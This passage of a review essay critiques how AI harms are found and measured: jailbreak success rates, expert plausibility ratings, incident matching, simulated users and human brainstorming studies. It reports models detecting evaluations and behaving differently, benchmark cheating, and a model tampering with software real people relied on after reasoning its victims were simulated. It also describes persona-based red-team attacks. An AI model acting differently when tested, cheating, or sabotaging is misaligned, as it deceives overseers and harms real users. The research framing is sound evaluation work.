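A 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues failed the first condition. Their new attack had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established one. But they gave the new attack 392 tries at each request and used a scoring model to pick the best response, while the established attack had only one response. If each try has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

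Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repeated requests without any special attack. They sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 fifty times, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 attacks on the same requests, and the best reached 88% with about as many tries. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of the attacks' success may have come from repetition.

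Some of those requests were barely harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a system's safety.

These problems matter less when the aim is to show that a failure exists. Replika told a user with depression that they didn't need anyone else, and any reader can judge whether that reply was harmful. Researchers need a reliable rate only to say how common such replies are or which system is safer.

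### What a plausibility rating measures

A stakeholder agent's finding doesn't include a response that researchers can label, so they usually ask experts to rate how plausible the finding is. Ideally, the experts don't know whether a person or a model wrote it, so that their opinion of AI can't affect the rating. Such ratings, like those Fröhling and colleagues collected, can filter out risks that are based on a misunderstanding of the product or make no sense.

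Plausibility ratings don't show that a harm will occur. A rater judges whether a story is coherent, and language models are very good at writing coherent stories. In the Futures Wheel, four steps lead from the AI use to the final impact. If each step has a 70% chance of following from the one before, every step looks plausible, but the whole chain has only a 24% chance of occurring (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Adding detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely, because more things have to happen.

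Raters also rarely find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster can compare each forecast with the next day's weather, but an expert who rates a griefbot's risks 4 out of 5 has no outcome to compare the rating with. The expert may also have read the same articles that the model learned from, in which case agreement between the expert and the model is not independent evidence. It would be more useful to ask experts for the probability that a specific harm will affect a given number of people by a given date, because researchers could later score the answer against what happened.

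### Looking for documented incidents

A documented incident is better evidence than a rating because it shows that a harm of this kind has happened at least once. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that finds such incidents for new products. The tool uses 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public record of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website for announcing new products.

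GPT-4o classifies every product and incident by eight features, including the technology, the field of use and the type of user. A ranking model then scores incidents higher if they share more features with the product or have a similar description. The tool shows the top five, and a language model describes how something similar might happen with the new product. For Selzy, an email marketing tool, one recommended incident involved researchers who had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only the descriptions suggested an incident in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge.

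Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 products, and GPT-4o judged the RiskLens recommendation more relevant in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2%). For 150 products from the following 20 months, it did so in 128 pairs (85.3%). They then added 13 features, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, based on users' comments, and the figure was 91.4%. They had also changed the judging criteria to reflect those comments, so the added features alone may not explain the rise from 86.2%.

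These percentages are based only on which of two incidents GPT-4o considered more relevant, so they are not the share of harms that RiskLens predicted. Nobody checked whether anyone later used Selzy for phishing. GPT-4o had also classified the features and supplied the 50,000 relevance ratings used to train the ranking model, so the tool may have done well partly by learning GPT-4o's preferences. Those preferences do seem reasonable, because GPT-4o agreed with the human choice on 86% of 50 pairs (κ = 0.71). One researcher made the human choices and a second verified them.

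Researchers could use similar matching to check a simulated harm list. A match would show that a harm is possible, though not that it will happen with this product. For a new kind of product, the lack of a match would be only weak evidence against the harm, because incidents involving new technology take time to happen and reach a database. Autonomous agents are a recent example. The share of products classified as such rose from 1% to 18% between Tang and colleagues' two periods of data collection. Slow harms, such as the weakening of a society's friendships, may never reach a database because no single event marks them. The systemic risks that interest Fröhling and colleagues are therefore among the hardest to check this way.

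### Predicting harms that appear later

One way to test a simulation is to describe a product as it was at launch, have agents list its harms, and count how many known incidents they anticipate. The count should include only incidents from after the end of the model's training data, and the agents must not have access to the web. Otherwise, the model may have already read about the incidents. An agent that warns about over-reliance on companion chatbots, for example, may be repeating the news. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can verify that it has done so.

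RiskLens was designed to retrieve known incidents, not to pass this test, so it matters less whether GPT-4o's training data already covered them. The results on the 150 later products show that the ranking still works on new products, but they don't show that it can predict new incidents.

Researchers could run the test without waiting years by using an older model. They could take one whose training data ends in 2023, describe to it products that existed then, and compare the harms it lists with what went wrong afterwards. They could start with the 1,688 newly documented incidents in Tang and colleagues' second collection, which covers November 2024 to June 2026, after removing any that happened before the model's cutoff but were recorded late.

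Even then, a vague list could do well, so the researchers should decide in advance how close a match must be. The people doing the matching shouldn't know who or what wrote each list. The researchers would also need a baseline, such as a list of the most common incidents from earlier years, because agents that can't beat it have shown only that old harms recur.

A fair score would count both the incidents that no agent named and the named harms that have not happened. The second count is hard to interpret, because a harm may still happen later, or a company may have prevented it after a warning. None of the studies of harm lists discussed here included such a test, so they don't show how often stakeholder agents are right.

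### Targets that recognise tests

For attacker agents, the equivalent question is whether real users get the same kinds of responses as simulated ones. They may not if the target detects that a user is simulated. Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often output statements that they are being evaluated, and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

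In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a judge model to assess the target's internal activity. The judge classified 43% of transcripts as ones where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

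Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 10% of real users in some situation, but to only 2% of simulated users when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of simulated conversations and treats the rest as real, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. Running ten times as many conversations would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

Evaluations can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was testing changed their performance substantially, and a false objective changed it in the opposite direction from the true one.

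A quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave a different result. In a single test environment, adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The two findings may not conflict, because the added line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

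A safe reply to a simulated user is therefore weak evidence of how a target would treat a real one, unless researchers have shown that the target's behaviour doesn't depend on suspecting a test. A harmful reply is harder to dismiss, even if the target seems to have thought that nobody real was involved. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software that real people outside the test relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its victims were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's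 reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Making simulated users more realistic

More realistic simulated users might be harder for a target to recognise as simulated, and their conversations would be better evidence about real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too similarly to one another, and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. In red-teaming, a user this agreeable might accept a refusal and move on, and so miss the failures that SAFE-Teen found when its simulated teenagers pushed back.

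Reading transcripts one at a time can miss this problem, because each polite user is believable and the pattern looks strange only across many users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) describes a test that puts simulated users in the same task scenarios as the people in 1,000 real conversations, across 16 types of chatbot use, and compares the simulated conversations with the real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) uses a related method that groups similar behaviours and compares how common each group is among real and simulated users.

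Training on real conversations may help more than using a larger model. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), small models fine-tuned to imitate real customers did well, while GPT-4o mini, working only from a prompt, scored very low for realism. One measure used a classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones. If the simulation were perfect, the classifier could do no better than guess.

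This approach will be harder to apply to users in distress, because their conversations are among the most difficult to collect and share. The customer researchers had to replace identifying details to protect privacy, which they think may have made the conversations seem less realistic. Red-teaming also needs a simulator that can produce the rare person in crisis, for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous, and a simulator could match the typical user well without ever producing such a person.

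## Does simulation help people who then look for harms themselves?

Most of the researchers who build these systems propose them as an aid to people, not a replacement. The agents can therefore be wrong sometimes, since a doubtful risk on their list does little damage if someone rejects it and thinks of a real one. But even an accurate list can lead people to miss harms if they stop looking beyond it. The studies that test simulation as an aid are all small, and they provide more evidence about how many harms people list with help than about what those people would have listed without it.

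### After the tool is gone

Wang and colleagues tested whether Farsight, the tool that suggests harms while people write prompts, still helps once people stop using it. Their 42 participants spent up to ten minutes alone listing harms of an email summariser, then up to 25 minutes with help on a toxicity classifier, then ten minutes alone on an article summariser. For the middle task, a third used Farsight, a third used a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and a third used a document combining Microsoft's guidance on harms with a published list of harm types.

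On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the document listed almost the same number (0.14 fewer). All three groups had the same amount of practice, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain. Participants also couldn't simply copy the tool's output about the classifier, although they could reuse a generic harm, such as bias, from one product to the next.

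Seven raters judged the extra harms to be about as likely and as severe as the earlier ones. But the raters barely agreed with one another (average kappas were 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so they could easily have missed a change in quality.

### Starting from the agents' risks

Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young people who used chatbots often, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and put them in 11 teams of three or four. Each team read a short report on a companion chatbot that included a list of risks, then used the Futures Wheel to work out further consequences. Five teams, chosen at random, got risks from the practitioners' workshops, and the other six got risks from the small-world network of agents.

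| Average risks per team | Practitioners' list | Agents' list |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

In Zhou and colleagues' study, teams with the agents' list wrote about 1.7 second-order risks for every first-order one, compared with 1.0 in the other teams. They wrote only 0.8 third-order risks for every second-order one, again compared with 1.0. The list seems to have helped teams find more second-order risks, but not to trace further consequences from them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it helped people think more deeply, which is a broader claim than these ratios seem to support.

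The paper calls the improvement significant but reports no significance test and no totals for individual teams. With five teams in one group and six in the other, the difference in totals would be significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test only if the standard deviation within the groups was below about 4. Team size could also have affected the result, since 40 people in 11 teams means seven teams of four and four teams of three, and the paper doesn't say how many of the larger teams got each list. The researchers counted and sorted the risks but didn't have anyone rate them, so some of the additional risks may be weak.

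The researchers also sorted the risks by topic. Teams with the agents' list had higher averages for human-computer interaction (8.2 against 6.0), socioeconomic and environmental harm (5.6 against 2.4) and failures of the AI system itself (3.5 against none). The other teams had a higher average only for privacy and security (1.5 against 1.0). These can't be simple averages over all the teams, because five teams averaging 1.5 would have listed 7.5 privacy risks. If the averages leave out teams with no risks in a category, the privacy figures don't show which group raised the subject more. Because socioeconomic and environmental harms are in one category, the figures also don't show whether any team thought of the environment.

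The lists may explain some of these differences. Each published list has 20 risks. The practitioners' list includes data breaches and another privacy problem, while the agents' list has no privacy risks. The agents' list has more technical failures, such as failing to notice that a user is in crisis. Each group of teams therefore seems to have done well on topics that its list already covered. Zhou and colleagues interpret the privacy result as a sign that practitioners' lists keep people focused on conventional risks, but by the same reasoning the agents' list may have kept its teams focused on system failures.

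The wording differs too. Several of the practitioners' entries name only a topic, such as "Possibilities of scams". The agents' entries usually describe an event and its effect, such as "Long or complex replies during distress could overwhelm and worry users." Using the Futures Wheel involves working out what happens next, which is easier to do for an event than for a topic. The agents' advantage might have been smaller if an editor had put both lists into the same style.

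### An AI in the workshop

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, teams of four to seven people worked on a shared online whiteboard, and half of the teams could ask GPT-4.1 for help during the session through a panel beside the board. The model could give a hint, write a risk, group similar notes or find related incidents. It mostly acted as an expert colleague or an organiser, not as an affected person, though it could write risks for a given persona.

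The researchers ran ten of these workshops with 54 people. Six were about a companion chatbot and four about a medical system that monitors kidneys and helps allocate transplants. Five experts rated the ideas. These are the results for risks:

| | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidney system, no AI | Kidney system, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Plausibility (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.70 |
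| Severity (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| Specific to this use (1 to 3) | 1.87 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.96 |
| Novelty (1 to 3) | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.80 |

The paper reports that chatbot teams with AI produced 48% more ideas, counting benefits and ways to reduce the risks, but only 20% more risks. The experts found those risks more plausible and severe, but no more specific or novel.

The researchers conclude that AI brought little improvement for the kidney system. Most of the ratings support this, but the teams with AI assistance identified risks that were significantly more specific to the product. The AI was more useful for avoiding a generic list with the kidney system than with the chatbot.

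The researchers think the AI amplifies expertise that a team already has. Most people know enough about chatbots to recognise a good suggestion and build on it. Few of the participants could have done the same for transplant medicine, and the model had no technical documents about the system to make up for this. The tool may also have suited the companion chatbot better because the researchers had developed it in five earlier workshops, all about that chatbot. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a current one might make more useful suggestions about transplant medicine.

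All of these explanations rest on very few teams. Each combination of product, brainstorming method and AI condition had one workshop, so the kidney comparison is between two teams with AI and two without. The teams with AI had 14 members in total, and those without had 11. The statistical analysis uses ratings of individual ideas, with no reported adjustment for ideas that came from the same team. One unusually good team could therefore produce a result that looks like an effect of the AI.

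### When should the AI step in?

An early version of the whiteboard tool posted an idea every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version posted ideas only when someone asked, and teams used it mostly when they had run out of ideas or time. One participant said that people under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said".

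The researchers advise changing the AI's role at each stage of a workshop. While people are coming up with ideas, the AI should check facts and hint at neglected areas, and it should suggest ideas only if the team gets stuck. Once the ideas are on the board, it can group them, find duplicates and point out themes with few entries. Near the end, it can propose solutions or an unexpected idea to restart the discussion.

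This advice comes from watching the teams and asking what they wanted. The researchers didn't assign some teams to get ideas early and others to get them late, so they can't say which timing leads to a better list. Participants' comfort still matters, since an organisation gains nothing from a tool its staff ignore. Teams may also learn more about a product's dangers by working them out themselves, which is one of the researchers' reasons for keeping the AI in the background.

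### Stories and simulated experts

Zhao and colleagues used language models to help people imagine harms without giving them a list of harms. They divided 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, into three groups of 15. All the participants attended a short tutorial and then filled in part of a model card, a document that describes an AI system's uses and limits. Each participant had to describe at least two good and two bad uses of a health product, such as an app that infers emotions from video of a person's face.

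One group started on the card straight after the tutorial. Another first read two five-sentence stories about the product, one in which it helped and one in which it did harm. Language models had written the stories by simulating a scene between, for example, a doctor and a patient, and then summarising it. The third group discussed such stories for about 15 minutes with three agents: a moderator that asked ethical questions and two that played experts, such as a doctor and an AI engineer.

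The researchers sorted the harms on the cards into 17 types:

| | No story | Story only | Story and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to health or well-being | 20 | 18 | 11 |
| Loss of a service or benefit | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Privacy violations | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| All other types | 13 | 27 | 39 |
| Total harms | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types named at least once | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Shannon entropy, in bits | 2.329 | 2.927 | 3.701 |

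Entropy here is H, a measure of diversity. By this measure, the three lists were as varied as lists spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types of harm. The groups listed similar numbers of harms, so the stories and discussion changed the kinds of harm people named far more than the number.

The paper's significance tests are no use as evidence, because the researchers ran t-tests on many resamples of the data. With enough resamples, this method can make almost any difference look significant, and the t-values run into the hundreds. The published counts still support a real difference. The gap between the first and last groups is 1.37, and chance would typically shift it by about 0.17 if every harm were independent. Harms from the same person are related, which makes the uncertainty larger, but probably not eight times larger.

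The cause of the difference is less clear. The discussion group's sessions lasted 45 to 55 minutes, compared with 30 to 45 for the group without stories, and its members had a moderator asking them what could go wrong. A human moderator might have done as well without the stories. The prompt used to generate the stories also told the model to include stereotyping, cultural misunderstanding and misuse of data, so participants who wrote about culture may have been repeating the researchers' concerns.

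The discussion group's coverage of all 17 types is also less impressive than it looks. Four types appeared only once in that group, and some of those could be sorting mistakes, given how often the two sorters disagreed. The 17 types leave out environmental harm, which is on the paper's fuller list but which none of the 45 people seem to have raised.

As a further check, Zhao and colleagues repeated the study with 150 simulated participants and found the same order, with entropies of 1.841, 2.208 and 3.159. This adds little evidence, because a model given text about cultural bias will readily list cultural bias as a harm. The simulated participants' harms were less varied than the real participants' in every condition, although there were more than three times as many of them. However, their answers included environmental harm three times.

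### Practitioners who write their own personas

Deng and colleagues studied people who attack a model instead of listing its harms. They asked 11 industry practitioners to rewrite harmful requests, first by hand for ten minutes, then with a menu of risk categories and attack styles for another ten. For the last half hour, the practitioners wrote personas, and software rewrote the requests to suit those personas. The practitioners could edit the results and ask for suggestions.

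All but one practitioner based their first-person persona on themselves, usually including hobbies and personal background. In the third person, they invented characters with useful skills, such as a spy who speaks three languages, and were more willing to push a character towards harmful content. One explained that "writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back."

This kind of distance might protect testers such as the South Korean graduates in Kim and colleagues' study, who found the task distressing. But the graduates' attacks were revealing because they drew on details from their own lives, which an invented spy couldn't have supplied. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave it to future work.

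Practitioners found some of the AI's rewrites useful even though they were unrealistic. One product designer wrote a persona of themselves, and the AI returned a prompt requesting a speech against the needs of disabled people, on the grounds that accessibility work wastes time. The designer would not have thought of this prompt, and it worked on the target. Another practitioner turned a suggestion about dance into a successful attack disguised as planning choreography. Several said that suggestions helped most when they were stuck on the same ideas, even if they didn't follow the suggestions. However, one observed that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, a fault researchers have also found in simulated survey respondents.

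People who edited the AI's prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), and people who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that refining prompts is a better use of time than writing more personas. But they counted successful attacks, not the share of attempts that succeeded, and each edited prompt is another chance to succeed. Writing personas also leaves less time for attacks, so the correlations would probably look similar even if the personas were excellent.

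All 11 people worked through the three methods in the same order and spent the most time on personas, so the study can't separate the effect of personas from the effect of practice. They also started from harmful requests that the researchers supplied, so the study, like the automated version, didn't test whether personas help anyone notice a new harm.

### Does a list steer people away from other harms?

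People's ideas tend to stay close to whatever they see first, an effect called anchoring. A team that first sees a list of harms from agents could miss some it would otherwise have raised. One participant in the whiteboard workshops worried that "it can influence us, maybe we would come with different ideas".

To detect anchoring, researchers have to check which harms people list less often after seeing the agents' list than similar people do without help. Counting the harms isn't enough, because a team that sees the agents' list could produce a longer list of its own and still leave out the one harm that only its members knew about.

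Zhou and colleagues can't make this comparison because every team started with a list. The topics in each list seem to reappear in the work of the teams that started with it, which suggests that the lists steered them, but the results don't show which ideas either list displaced. Wang and colleagues had each person work alone before and after using the tool, which is a better design for this comparison. But their statistical comparison covers the number, likelihood and severity of the harms, not whether people stopped mentioning some kinds of harm.

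*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* compared teams that brainstormed with and without AI. Fewer than a quarter of the assisted teams' 380 ideas came directly from the model, so people in those teams wrote at least 285 themselves, while the unassisted teams wrote 261. Both groups wrote roughly ten ideas per person, so the AI doesn't seem to have reduced how much people contributed. The researchers compared the ideas mainly by their average ratings, which can't show whether teams missed particular harms.

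Zhao and colleagues provide the most useful data on anchoring, although they didn't set out to measure it. All seven types of harm that people named without a story also appeared in both groups that had stories. But mentions of privacy fell from 14 to 8 in the discussion group, while the total number of harms rose slightly, so new kinds of harm partly replaced familiar ones. That may be an improvement if the familiar ones were repetitive, but one of the products listens to people with dementia all day, and fewer mentions of privacy could mean that someone missed a serious problem with it.

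None of these studies ran a direct test, which would randomly assign teams to three conditions: no list, the agents' list at the start, or the agents' list only after the team has written its own. Researchers would then compare the individual harms each team listed, not just totals or types. They would need several teams in each condition, because even two unaided teams might list different harms, and an assisted team could miss a harm by chance.

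The order matters because each choice has drawbacks. Zhou and colleagues want the list to come first, so that people don't spend their energy on obvious risks. Buçinca and colleagues recommended AHA! mainly as a second check, and one whiteboard participant said that nobody on the team wanted the AI's help until they had come up with their own ideas. It seems safer to ask participants first when they have experience that a model lacks. Hearing about a harm that nobody else in the exercise could have named is worth half an hour spent on obvious risks.
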